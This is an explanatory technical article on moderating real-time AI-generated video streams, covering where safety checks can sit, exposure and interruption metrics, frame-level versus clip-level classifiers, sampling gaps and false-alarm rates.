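# Moderating Real-Time Generated Video: Frame-by-Frame and Temporal Classification

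## How live generated video reaches the viewer and where it can be checked

In real-time video generation, an AI model produces video fast enough for a person to watch it as it is made. The viewer can type or speak instructions that change the picture while it plays. Companies use this for talking characters, worlds that a user walks through and filters that redraw a live camera feed. Moderating such video means finding and stopping material that a viewer should not see, such as nudity or violence. A moderator can scan an ordinary generated video before anyone watches it, but a live stream has no finished file until it ends, so the moderator has to score the picture as it appears. The simplest way to do that is to treat every frame as a separate photograph. Whether the moderator must also examine how one frame follows another depends partly on how the generator builds its stream and how much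 time that leaves for a check.

### From a finished clip to a stream

Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. An offline generator does this for all the frames of a clip together. *Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a streaming model from Tsinghua University and the company Shengshu, notes that no part of the clip is clean until the last step. The user therefore waits minutes, sometimes tens of minutes, and then receives the whole video. That wait is useful to a moderator, who can check the whole video before the user sees any of it. The video-generation company Runway promises on its safety page to catch potentially harmful content "before it reaches users", and it can keep that promise for a finished file by withholding it.

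A streaming generator works in short pieces called chunks. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, write one step of the process as

$$(z_t, S_t) = G_\theta(\epsilon_t, c, S_{t-1})$$

The generator $G_\theta$ takes fresh noise $\epsilon_t$, the user's instruction $c$ and a stored memory $S_{t-1}$ of what it has made so far. It returns a latent $z_t$, which is a compressed version of the new chunk of video, and an updated memory. A decoder turns the latent into frames, which the system releases immediately, and the next step starts from the updated memory.

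Chunk length varies widely between models. MirageLSD, a model from the start-up Decart that restyles live camera feeds, generates one frame at a time, according to The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD, an AI model that transforms live video feeds*. The generator that Cao and colleagues used for most of their tests produces 81 frames in seven chunks. Each chunk has about 12 frames, or three quarters of a second of video at 16 frames per second. MiniMax H3 Max Director, a model run by the hosting company fal, generates much longer chunks of 10 seconds, as Ozuysal (2026) explains in *What is MiniMax H3 Max Director & How To Use It?*. It carries 39 frames of each chunk over as context for the next.

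Short chunks leave little time for a safety check. Runway (2026) published timings for Characters, its product for live conversation with an animated figure. Each step produces four frames, so at 24 frames per second the system needs a new step every 167 milliseconds. Generating the latent takes 151 milliseconds. Decoding takes another 119, but Runway runs the decoder on a separate device while the generator starts on the next four frames, so decoding does not hold up generation. A safety check that ran between steps on the generator's hardware would have 16 milliseconds. On its own hardware, a check could keep up with the stream without slowing it, but it would delay everything the viewer saw by the length of the check. Characters already takes 1.75 seconds to begin answering after a user stops speaking, before any network delay, so another half-second would be noticeable.

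The stored memory matters to a moderator too, because flaws and harm in it can carry into later frames. Runway's engineers keep every earlier latent in context, and Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes how a small flaw in one frame grows into a large distortion later, because the model builds each frame on the ones before. Cao and colleagues point out that a harmful chunk in memory similarly pulls later chunks toward it, so the harm remains even after the instruction changes. Steering the stream somewhere safer is therefore unreliable, and the guards they test halt the stream instead. Vidu S1's memory is a sliding window of recent material plus a fixed reference, made of the user's opening image and the first thing the model generated. A harmful chunk in the middle of a stream should eventually drop out of that window, but anything wrong with the opening would stay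 in context for the whole session.

### Exposure and interruption

Nobody can take back a frame that a viewer has seen. A moderator of finished clips either blocks a clip or misses it, whereas a moderator of streams can be right and still late. Cao and colleagues therefore measure a guard by its exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer has seen before the guard acts:

$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t$$

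Here $\nu$ is the onset, the first chunk that a viewer should not see, $\tau$ is the chunk at which the guard acts, $N$ is the number of chunks in the stream, and $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$. If the guard never acts, $\tau$ is $N+1$ and the sum runs to the end of the stream. Suppose a stream has seven chunks of 12 frames and every frame from the third chunk on is harmful. A guard that stops the stream at chunk 5 lets chunks 3 and 4 through, so the exposure is 24. If it stops the stream at chunk 3, the exposure is zero, and if it never acts, the exposure is 60.

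Exposure doesn't mean much on its own, because a guard could reduce it to zero by halting every stream at the first chunk. Cao and colleagues therefore pair it with the interruption rate, the probability that a guard ever interrupts a harmless stream, which also doesn't mean much on its own.

Multiplying a delay by the frame rate gives the number of frames the viewer is exposed to in that time. A half-second delay is 12 frames at 24 frames per second, the rate of Characters and of the explorable worlds in Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026). It is 8 frames on the generator that Cao and colleagues used, which runs at 16 frames per second, and 21 on Vidu S1 at its top speed of 42. Exposure is therefore easier to compare across generators in seconds than in frames.

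The count also depends on who decides that a frame is harmful. Labelling every frame by hand was not feasible, so Cao and colleagues used automatic labels from several image classifiers and a video language model (a model that answers questions about video in text). They then asked 50 people to judge 790 chunks without seeing those labels. When arguable cases counted as harmful, people judged 96.1% of the chunks labelled harmful to be harmful, and 82.8% of the chunks that people judged harmful also had a harmful label. The labels were weakest on harmful sequences of actions, where frame order matters most.

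### Where a check can sit

The request is the earliest place to check. A check there runs before the viewer sees anything, but it delays the first frame. That delay was negligible when generation took minutes. New Atlas reported on a demonstration by Runway and Nvidia in which the first frame appeared less than 100 milliseconds after the prompt. The text filter that Cao and colleagues tested takes about 40 milliseconds, so it could lengthen the wait on such a system by nearly half.

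Several makers of live video describe checks of this kind. Decart screens prompts and reference images on its servers before applying them, and when it rejects one, the stream continues under the previous prompt. Its customers can add their own prompt filter, but if they connect through the proxy arrangement in its documentation, they cannot filter the picture, because the video travels directly between Decart and the end user. fal also rejects prompts that breach its content policy. Reactor, another host of real-time models, ends the session when a prompt or image violates its rules. Google warns in *Get started with Project Genie*, the help page for a prototype that generates 60-second explorable worlds, that it may refuse some inputs, and it invites users to flag offensive clips afterwards. None of these accounts describes a scan of the frames while they play. This is weak evidence that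 no such scan exists, since companies have reasons not to publish their defences, but it does suggest that the companies rely heavily on checking requests.

How well prompt screening works depends on the request. In the main benchmark of Cao and colleagues, where every unsafe prompt is explicit about the harmful content, the text filter blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts and none of the 225 harmless ones. It blocked 21.8% of another 509 requests that never mention a harm. Some of those 509 were innocent requests on risky subjects, and 23.8% of the streams they produced contained harmful content, compared with 2.7% for ordinary requests. Screening the text could not have caught those streams. Camera filters such as MirageLSD also take live video as input, so screening the prompt and a reference image leaves most of the input unscreened.

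The next thing that can be checked after the request is the generator's internal state, which exists before the decoder produces any frames. Cao and colleagues found that a small model can score this state in 1.8 milliseconds per chunk without holding back any video from the viewer. The score is too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and only a company that runs the generator can access the internal state.

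A moderator can also examine the decoded frames and release them only if they pass. This is the closest equivalent to the older method of scanning a finished file. Harm that the moderator recognises never reaches the viewer, but every chunk it checks is delayed. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the video language model took 322 milliseconds per chunk. They regard that as small compared with generation, which took 1.87 seconds per chunk on their hardware. But each chunk contains only three quarters of a second of video, so their generator was too slow to keep up with playback. In a product that does keep up, 322 milliseconds would be a much larger share of the user's wait.

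Long chunks leave more time for checking. According to fal's *H3 Max Director*, the model underlying Director renders a 5-second clip in under 3 seconds. If Director keeps to that speed, it gets about two seconds further ahead of the viewer for every five seconds of video, and a moderator could examine an entire 10-second chunk before its first frame plays. But long chunks also make the video slower to respond, because a new instruction affects only chunks that the model has not generated yet. Products that must respond fastest, such as explorable worlds and conversations, therefore have the least time for a check before release.

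Checking after release adds no delay, because frames go to the viewer and the moderator at the same time, and the moderator cuts the stream if it finds something harmful. The number of frames the viewer sees between the start of the harm and the cut is the frame rate multiplied by the sum of three waits: until the moderator receives a harmful frame, until it reaches a verdict, and until the stream stops. The first wait depends on the sampling rate. A moderator that scores one frame per second may let almost a second of harm pass before it receives any of it. At 24 frames per second, that is up to 24 frames, in addition to those shown while it reaches a verdict. A playback buffer can reduce the total, since the player could still discard frames that have arrived but not yet appeared.

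The last place to check the video is the saved file. A scan at that stage has every frame in order and no time pressure, but the live viewer has already watched the video, so the scan protects only the people who would receive the file later. With a model like Vidu S1, which can stream indefinitely, the file may also not be complete for a long time.

### Runway's system of September 2026

Runway has published the fullest account of a commercial design that scans the stream itself. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system the company had tested ahead of real-time models it planned to release in the following months. Its figures therefore come from Runway's own testing, not from public use.

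Runway's system combines three of the checks above. Runway first screens the user's input with safety classifiers and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. If the input passes, generation starts, and Runway sends frames to a fast moderation model while the stream plays. If the model detects prohibited content, the stream stops. Finally, Runway scans the whole video before the user can download or share it.

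For the live stage, Runway chose CoPE-B, a classifier from the company Zentropi. CoPE-B is a small set of weights added to Gemma 4, an open model with 25.2 billion parameters. Gemma 4 uses only 3.8 billion of them in any one pass, so CoPE-B answers about as quickly as a model with 4 billion parameters. A review takes less than 0.5 seconds on average. McDowell gives two figures for how long missed material may stay on screen, "less than a second" and "less than half a second". At 24 frames per second, those are fewer than 24 frames and fewer than 12. The longer figure may include the time to pick up the frame and stop the stream as well as the review, but McDowell does not explain it. Some reviews may also take longer than the average, and the post gives neither the sampling rate nor the interruption rate, so an outsider cannot work out the exposure or tell how often the system cuts off harmless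 video.

In Runway's tests, the input screen blocked the worst content, but borderline inputs sometimes passed it and produced brief glimpses of prohibited nudity before the video was halted.

McDowell justifies the final scan by noting that a single frame can look fine and yet be "problematic in the context of the full video". Here a vendor acknowledges the weakness of frame-by-frame moderation, but Runway's final scan runs only after the stream has ended. It keeps such a video from spreading. During the stream, only the input screen and the fast model can protect the viewer from this kind of harm, and McDowell does not specify whether that model receives frames singly or in groups.

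### Stills and sequences

The two arrangements call for different kinds of moderator. A frame-level classifier scores each still image without information about the frames before or after it. A clip-level classifier takes several frames in order and gives them one score. Cao and colleagues give the example of a figure stepping over a railing. Any one frame may show only a person beside the railing, so a classifier needs the sequence to tell climbing over it from standing next to it.

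Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit while cleaning the training data for Vidu S1. Some of their filters were image models that scored sampled frames. These made mistakes because they lacked information about the rest of the video, so the team added a model that processes the whole clip. They report no error rates, and they were filtering for picture quality and many other things as well as safety. They also had finished clips, which a live moderator does not have.

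In a chunked stream, a clip-level classifier often reacts as quickly as a frame-level one, because the decoder delivers a chunk's 12 frames together and neither classifier has to wait longer for its input. When a generator emits one frame at a time, the clip-level classifier has to look back at frames the viewer has already seen. It also has to do this on a chunked stream when the harm develops slowly. An action that takes three seconds spans about four chunks of the kind Cao and colleagues studied, and a classifier that reads each chunk in isolation can miss it for the same reason that a frame-level classifier misses the step over the railing.

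## Judging each frame on its own

A company that already moderates photos can check video with much the same classifier. According to its engineering blog, Yelp picks some frames from each uploaded video, scores them with a model built on its photo classifier, and combines the scores. If the combined score is too high, Yelp hides the video until a person has reviewed it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells image and video moderation as separate products, but according to its *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*, both use the same model, and the video product scores about two frames per second. For live streams, AWS suggests using the image product, with the customer choosing which frames to send.

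### From frame scores to a decision

A moderator with many frame scores needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns them into a decision to act. The usual rule takes the highest score. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the streaming study, write it as

$$b = \max_{i \in I} s(f_i)$$

Here $I$ is the set of frames the moderator samples, and $s(f_i)$ is the classifier's score for frame $f_i$, between 0 and 1. The moderator blocks the video if $b$ is above a threshold. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version of this rule that NVIDIA uses on its video generators. NVIDIA's filter converts every frame into a list of numbers that summarises the image, and a small classifier uses that list to label the frame safe or unsafe. The filter flags the whole video if any frame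 is labelled unsafe.

A live moderator can stop the stream at the first frame whose score passes the threshold, without knowing the maximum score over the whole stream. The verdict is the same as if it had waited for the end, because the maximum passes the threshold if any one frame does.

To set the threshold, an operator runs the classifier on harmless videos and picks a value that few of them exceed. This takes many harmless videos. Cao, Guo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.45, which blocked 5% of their harmless clips, but they had only 30 such clips. When they resampled those 30, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88.

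Taking the maximum also means that each extra score increases the chance of both catching harm and raising a false alarm. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful teen videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, shows this tradeoff on a small scale. Its model reads a sequence of frames from each video. With a single run per video, it caught 91.4% of the harmful videos and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. When the researchers ran it at four sampling rates and flagged a video if any run did, it caught 96.6% and wrongly flagged 8.0%.

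### The sampling gap

A moderator that skips frames can miss harm that its classifier would have recognised. Suppose it takes $r$ samples per second, so that one sample follows another after $1/r$ seconds, and suppose that a burst of harm lasts $d$ seconds and starts at a random moment. If the burst is shorter than the interval between samples, at most one sample can fall inside it. The probability that one does is the length of the burst divided by the length of the interval, or $d \div (1/r) = rd$. A longer burst always contains a sample, so in general

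$$P(\text{sampled}) = \min(1,\ rd)$$

Sampling two frames per second from a 24-frame-per-second stream gives any one frame a 2 in 24 chance of being selected, or about 8%.

| Length of the harm at 24 frames per second | 1 sample per second | 2 per second | 4 per second | 8 per second | Every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 4% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 frames | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
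| 6 frames | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 frames | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are upper limits on detection, because the classifier still has to recognise the frame it receives. If it recognises 80% of such frames, the 8% falls to under 7%.

A moderator is more likely to sample a burst if bursts recur. If a stream contains ten one-frame bursts at random moments, the chance of sampling at least one of them at two samples per second is $1 - (11/12)^{10}$, or 58%. But the bursts may not be random. A generator that builds its stream in chunks could tend to produce a flaw at the same position in every chunk, and a moderator that always samples a different position would never receive it. Varying the sampling times at random would avoid that.

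Harm that stays on screen once it starts can't fall entirely between samples, so sparse sampling only delays its discovery, by half the sampling interval on average. At two samples per second, the average delay is a quarter of a second, or six frames of a 24-frame-per-second stream.

The obvious remedy is to score every frame, but this is expensive. AWS quotes $0.001 per image, so moderating an hour of video costs $7.20 at two frames per second and $86.40 at 24. AWS notes that sampling less often saves money but risks missing content between samples.

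Scoring every frame closes this gap, but it may not help much with harm that is hard to recognise in a still. Cao, Guo and colleagues generated clips of harmful actions that unfold in stages. When their frame checker scored 8 of a clip's 97 frames, or about two per second at 24 frames per second, 12.5% of the clips passed even though a video language model judged them harmful. When it scored all 97, 9.6% still did, so most of the misses were not caused by skipped frames. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that receive all the sampled frames together. On harm spread across a clip, three such models improved sharply up to about eight frames and hardly at all from there to 64.

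### A test on a streaming generator

These results come from finished clips. The most detailed test of frame moderators on streamed video is the study by Cao and colleagues that introduced exposure as a measure. They generated video with Self-Forcing, a small, fast model that another group trained to imitate the slower Wan2.1. Each 81-frame stream lasts about five seconds.

The comparison uses 599 streams, 225 from harmless prompts and 374 from unsafe ones. The harmless prompts include real requests from video generator users. The unsafe ones cover pornography, violence and gore, disturbing imagery, and harmful sequential actions, where the order of events creates the danger. Each unsafe prompt has a direct version, which opens on the harmful scene, and a late version, which puts an ordinary scene before it.

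The automatic harm labels are based on five signals. Four score single frames, and two of those are nudity detectors. The fifth is the video language model, which scores a whole chunk. A chunk counts as harmful if any of the five signals passes its threshold, and Cao and colleagues set the thresholds so that fewer than 1% of harmless chunks would be labeled harmful. By these labels, 292 of the 374 unsafe prompts produced harmful video.

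The video language model is also one of the moderators under test, so the labels could favour it. Cao and colleagues therefore relabelled all 4,193 chunks with SafeWatch-8B, a model that checks video against written safety policies and shares no training data with the five signals. *SafeWatch* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, criticises image-based guardrails as slow and inaccurate on video, so it is not neutral on frame-level moderation either. The two sets of labels agreed on 82.8% of chunks, and on 87.0% once both had the same rate of false positives on harmless chunks. SafeWatch-8B was less strict, marking 22.0% of chunks as harmful against 38.1%. By its labels, the undefended generator showed 28.84 harmful frames per stream, compared with 46.25 by the original labels. The defences that the researchers re-scored kept the same ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the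 exact figures.

In the 50-person audit, counting arguable chunks as safe instead of harmful lowers the labels' precision from 96.1% to 81.4% and raises their recall from 82.8% to 87.1%. The participants saw each chunk as six frames side by side in one image, not as video, so they could see the order of events but not the movement. That may partly explain why the labels are least certain for sequential actions.

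The frame moderator halts a stream when its detectors find a harmful frame. Cao and colleagues ran it at five sampling rates and compared it with the video language model reading every chunk:

| Defence | Frames scored per harmless stream | Exposure (harmful frames shown per unsafe stream) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.25 |
| Frame moderator, 1 per second | 6.0 | 14.20 |
| Frame moderator, 2 per second | 11.0 | 12.10 |
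| Frame moderator, 4 per second | 20.9 | 10.67 |
| Frame moderator, 8 per second | 40.7 | 9.67 |
| Frame moderator, 16 per second (every frame) | 80.3 | 9.36 |
| Video language model on every chunk | 80.1 | 0.91 |

Sampling once per second removes more than two thirds of the exposure. Scoring every frame takes 13 times as much scoring and removes another 4.84 frames, but the last doubling, from 8 samples per second to 16, removes only 0.31 of those. Scoring every frame leaves no sampling gap, so the remaining 9.36 frames of exposure must have other causes.

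The harm in this test is also mostly long-lasting: in 80% of the harmful streams, every chunk after the onset was harmful too. The test therefore measures the delay that sparse sampling causes, but provides little evidence about short bursts, where the formula predicts that sampling matters most. A moderator that samples once or twice per second could do much worse on a generator that produces harmful content only briefly, like the nudity that got past Runway's input screen.

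The frame moderator was also slower, taking 2.46 seconds to score every frame of a chunk with its detectors, compared with 0.32 seconds for the video language model. A service could use a lighter image classifier, but judging frames separately doesn't by itself make moderation fast.

The gap between the two moderators persisted when Cao and colleagues changed the test. On streams about three times as long, the frame moderator left 18.85 harmful frames when scoring every frame, and the video model left 2.09. On LongLive, another streaming generator, the figures were 12.48 and 0.60. But both generators descend from Wan2.1, so these tests don't show whether the result holds for unrelated designs.

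### Which kinds of harm get through

The results by category only partly support the expectation that a frame moderator does worst where the harm depends on the order of events. The frame moderator scores all 16 frames per second in this table too.

| Category and start of the harm | Streams | No defence | Frame moderator | Video model on every chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography, direct | 56 | 68.77 | 4.82 | 0.00 |
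| Pornography, late | 56 | 60.12 | 27.96 | 0.00 |
| Violence, direct | 56 | 54.61 | 8.36 | 0.02 |
| Violence, late | 56 | 40.11 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| Disturbing imagery, direct | 38 | 59.13 | 10.74 | 3.45 |
| Disturbing imagery, late | 38 | 39.37 | 4.08 | 1.71 |
| Sequential action, direct | 36 | 15.69 | 6.58 | 0.86 |
| Sequential action, late | 38 | 12.29 | 6.95 | 0.47 |

On sequential action, the frame moderator removed 58% of the exposure in direct streams, where the harm came at once, and 43% in late ones. It removed more than 80% in every other row except late pornography. It stopped only 42% of the direct sequential-action streams and 24% of the late ones. The video model stopped 47% and 61% respectively, so it was also unreliable on them. The video model's exposure is low partly because few frames in these streams are labelled harmful.

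In the late pornography streams, the frame moderator let through 27.96 frames per stream, nearly six times as many as in the direct version, and failed to stop a third of the streams. The video model let through none. The frame moderator's result is surprising because it scored every frame, and nudity is the easiest of these harms to see in a photograph.

### A weaker model or missing time

Cao and colleagues conclude that the model making the final judgement must process the chunk as a clip. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because the two moderators differ in more than their access to temporal information. One is a set of specialised image detectors, some of them old and small, and the other is a large general-purpose model that might also outperform them on a single photograph.

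The category results can be used to estimate how much each explanation matters. Weighted by the number of streams, late pornography accounts for half of the difference in exposure between the frame moderator and the video model, although it makes up only 15% of the unsafe streams. Sequential action, the one category defined by order, accounts for about a seventh. The rest comes from harm that a single frame can show. Motion may help a model recognise some of that harm, but better image recognition is a simpler explanation for most of the remaining difference.

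In the late version, the generator has to continue from an ordinary scene, so the people in it may end up further from the camera, or in poses and lighting that the nudity detectors handle badly. Cao and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the same detectors did well on the direct version.

The length of a chunk supports the same conclusion. The video model processes three quarters of a second at a time. Cao and colleagues write, in discussing a different part of their system, that this is too short for the order of frames to carry much information. If so, order can't be the main reason the model does so well on a single chunk.

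Another part of the difference comes from timing. The frame moderator checks each chunk after the viewer has received it, whereas the video model classifies it beforehand. When Cao and colleagues also held each chunk back for the frame moderator, its exposure at 16 samples per second fell from 9.36 frames to 7.27, which removed about a quarter of the difference.

The video model helped set the labels it was scored against, but this does not alone explain its strong results. When Cao and colleagues left it out of the labelling and counted only harm that the frame detectors flag, the undefended generator showed 30.36 harmful frames, and the video model let through just 0.91. It therefore caught nearly all the harm visible in single frames, which would also be expected if it is simply better at recognising harm.

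A cleaner test would give one model the frames of a chunk separately, then together in order, and compare the verdicts. Cao, Guo and colleagues ran part of this test on 29 finished clips in which every frame had passed a simpler checker. Shown one frame at a time, a video language model flagged only 24.1% of the clips. But the same model had helped select them by judging them harmful when it saw several frames in order, so it was bound to flag more of them when shown the sequence.

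### Requests that never name the harm

A frame moderator beat Cao and colleagues' proposed system in one of their own tests, which used the 509 requests that never mention a harm. One request is for a butcher's shop in summer whose power has been off for three days, and another is for a hospital corridor where the lights go out one by one. Others are for ordinary footage of risky subjects, such as an amateur boxing match or a life drawing class.

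Most of the resulting streams were harmless, so even with no defence the average exposure was only 7.91 frames. A frame moderator sampling twice per second reduced it to 2.08. The researchers' two-stage system, which runs the video model only on chunks selected using a score that takes little compute, reduced it to 3.26. The frame moderator also scored about twice as many frames of each harmless stream as the two-stage system, but it still sampled sparsely, at 11 frames per stream.

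Cao and colleagues explain that a single frame can show most harm that the prompt didn't ask for. Their lightweight score was also trained on streams where the prompt did ask for harm, so it was weaker on streams where it didn't. The frame moderator therefore beat a system that often failed to call its video model, not the video model itself. When the video model was run on every chunk in roughly half of this set, it left 2.03 frames. The streams differ, so this figure is only loosely comparable with 2.08, but it shows no sign of the tenfold difference in the main benchmark.

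The researchers also changed the request partway through a stream. With no defence, the unsafe changes led to 10.93 harmful frames per stream. The two-stage system reduced this to 6.63, the frame moderator at two samples per second to 4.02, and the video model run on every chunk to 1.48. The frame moderator again beat the two-stage system, but this time the video model was clearly better than both.

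These streams are probably closer to what a commercial service has to catch, since a prompt filter blocks nearly all explicit requests. For a service with a good filter, 2.08 may be a better estimate of how many harmful frames remain after frame moderation than the main benchmark's 12.10.

### Still frames and motion in matched models

Older research on filmed video comes closer to separating the effect of a model's strength from the effect of giving it information across frames. In *Video pornography detection through deep learning techniques and motion information*, Perez, Avila and colleagues (2016) trained one version of the image network GoogLeNet on still frames, sampled once per second, and another on optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture moves between neighbouring frames. They tested both on 2,000 videos, half of them pornographic. The other half included wrestling,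 swimming and beach scenes, where a classifier that reacts to bare skin raises false alarms and motion ought to help.

Still frames alone gave 96.0% accuracy, optical flow alone gave 94.4%, and averaging the two networks' scores gave 96.4%. The improvement over still frames was statistically significant but amounts to about eight videos in 2,000. Training the still-image network further on pornography, instead of relying on what it had learned from general photographs, raised its accuracy by 1.4 points, more than three times as much as adding motion did.

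*Spatiotemporal CNNs for Pornography Detection in Videos* (da Silva and Marana, 2018) collects results for a smaller set of 800 videos, and they follow the same pattern. The networks of Perez and colleagues reached 97.0% with still frames, 95.8% with optical flow and 97.9% with both. The scores behind these averages varied by about two points between test splits, so we can't tell from this set whether motion helps. Using motion didn't make up for a weaker model. Two networks that da Silva and Marana tried, which process blocks of consecutive frames, reached only 95.1% and 91.8%. Moreira, Avila and colleagues, who had argued in 2016 that labelling frames individually ignores important information in motion, reached 95.0% with a motion descriptor they designed by hand.

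In these studies, a classifier labels a whole video, often several minutes long, so it can misjudge many frames and still label the video correctly. A live moderator has to recognise the first harmful frames, and information about motion might help more there. The studies also predate generated video. Still, they make it unlikely that a lack of motion information is the main cause of the frame moderator's trouble with late pornography.

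Detecting violence should depend more on movement, since a punch and a friendly gesture can look alike in a still. *Optimizing Violence Detection in Video Classification Accuracy through 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports a test on hockey footage in which only the number of frames changed. A network that analysed one frame at a time reached 84.6% accuracy at best, and one that analysed three together reached 94.9%. With ten frames, accuracy fell to 79.5%. These percentages fit a test set of 39 clips. If the test set was that size, the three-frame network classified only four more clips correctly than the single-frame network, which is too small a difference to rely on.

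A larger comparison suggests that the image model also matters a great deal for detecting violence. In *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition*, Savchenko and Tsypliakova (2026) classified about 77,000 frames from 17 test videos as violent or not. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed violence and false alarms. Their best systems used an image network to describe each frame and a small second network to process the descriptions in sequence. With the same second network, switching to a stronger image network raised F1 from 0.719 to 0.782. None of the networks designed for video scored above 0.671, and systems that added optical flow reached at most 0.735.

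The second network matters too. When Savchenko and Tsypliakova kept one of the video networks and replaced a simple sequence reader with a more capable one, F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.647. The more capable reader runs through each clip forwards and backwards, so a live moderator could use it only by waiting for later frames. All of the leading systems read frames in sequence, so we don't know how well the best image network would have done on single frames.

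## False alarms when many frames are scored each second

A moderator that scores every frame of a stream makes tens of thousands of decisions an hour, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless stream. An error rate that would be excellent for a photo service can therefore be far too high for live video.

### From one frame to a whole stream

Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier wrongly flags a harmless frame. If its errors on different frames are independent, it passes all $N$ frames of a harmless stream with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

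$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

An hour of video at 24 frames per second has 86,400 frames. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless frame in 100,000 has about a 58% chance of raising a false alarm in that hour. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, a false alarm is almost certain, and the average is about 8.6 per hour.

| Harmless frames wrongly flagged | 81 frames (about 5 seconds at 16 per second) | One minute at 24 per second | One hour at 24 per second |
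|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 56% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 1.4% | 58% |

To interrupt only 1% of harmless hours, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 8.6 million.

Some streams have no fixed end and therefore no $N$, so the mean time between false alarms is a more useful measure for them. A moderator that scores $r$ frames per second raises $pr$ false alarms per second on average, so the mean time between them is $1/(pr)$ seconds. At 24 frames per second, that is 69 minutes for a classifier that wrongly flags one frame in 100,000, and 7 minutes for one that wrongly flags one in 10,000.

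### Error rates of current moderators

Published error rates are much higher than these. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested their company's child-safety filter alongside several public image moderators. Every model wrongly flagged about one in 100 of 11,685 photographs without people, even though such photographs are an easy test for a detector of sexual content. If errors were independent, a frame moderator with that rate would interrupt more than half of harmless five-second streams.

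The same study used 371 harder images labelled "safe" from the sexual category of a public benchmark. From the precision and recall that Panchal and colleagues report, we calculate that the moderator FalconsAI wrongly flagged 27 of these images (7%), Freepik 79 (21%) and NudeNet 188 (51%). FalconsAI had the lowest rate but missed 59% of the unsafe images. The streaming study by Cao and colleagues used NudeNet as one of its detectors for labelling harm. An operator can reduce its false alarms by raising the threshold, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) does by setting it at 0.8, but this also lets more harmful content through.

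Image checkers also misclassify generated images. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three checkers agreed with human judgement on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of 400 generated images, though the disagreements include missed harm as well as false alarms.

The available false-alarm figures for generated video are for finished clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how often the video generator's safety system blocked harmless output, from 0.9% for material related to extremism and hate to 5.4% for material related to self-harm. The system scanned frames, captions and audio transcripts. Testers wrote the prompts for these clips to probe the system's limits, so ordinary requests would probably have led to fewer false blocks.

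In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) sorted AI-generated clips into six harmful categories and a safe one. GPT-5.4 and SafeWatch-8B each put 9.2% of the harmless clips into a harmful category, and the researchers' own system misclassified 20.5% of them. The results also show that training a model to detect more harm can increase false alarms. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model, flagged only 4.4% of harmless clips but missed nearly all harm in several categories. After training on video safety data, it detected much more of the harm in those categories but flagged 55% of the harmless clips.

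Rates like these depend heavily on which harmless material the test includes. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard for chat models that also accept images. Versions of the guard wrongly blocked between 6% and 15% of harmless queries on tests of over-blocking, but the average was 4% to 5% on real text queries and below 1% on real traffic that included images. A live video service might also see fewer false alarms than the hard benchmarks suggest, but none of these studies measured the rate used in the formula, which is the rate per frame on ordinary generated video.

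### Errors that come in runs

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in video they are not. If a classifier mistakes a beach scene for nudity, it will usually make the same mistake a 24th of a second later because the picture has hardly changed. Errors therefore come in runs, and a moderator that stops the stream at the first flagged frame raises only one false alarm per run.

Statisticians describe this clustering with a number between 0 and 1 called the extremal index, written $\theta$. In a long sequence whose general behaviour stays the same, crossings of a high threshold come in clusters with an average size of $1/\theta$, a result that *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) traces to work by Leadbetter in 1983. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) gives an equivalent description: the highest of $N$ dependent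 scores behaves like the highest of $\theta N$ independent ones. We can therefore call $\theta N$ the effective number of independent frames and correct the formula to

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \approx 1-(1-p)^{\theta N}$$

The mean time between false alarms becomes $1/(\theta p r)$ seconds.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000, and its errors come in runs that average 24 frames, or one second. Then $\theta$ is 1/24, and an hour of video is equivalent to 3,600 independent frames instead of 86,400. The chance of a false alarm in that hour falls from almost 100% to about 30%, and the mean time between false alarms rises from 7 minutes to 2 hours and 47 minutes. The classifier still flags the same number of harmless frames on average, but in fewer places.

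An operator can estimate $\theta$ by applying the classifier to harmless video and dividing the number of runs of flagged frames by the number of flagged frames. With 240 flagged frames in 10 runs, the estimate is 1/24. To count the runs, the operator needs a rule for when one ends and another begins. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) sets a minimum gap and counts two threshold crossings as part of the same run unless at least that many observations below the threshold separate them. A longer minimum gap merges more runs and lowers the estimate.

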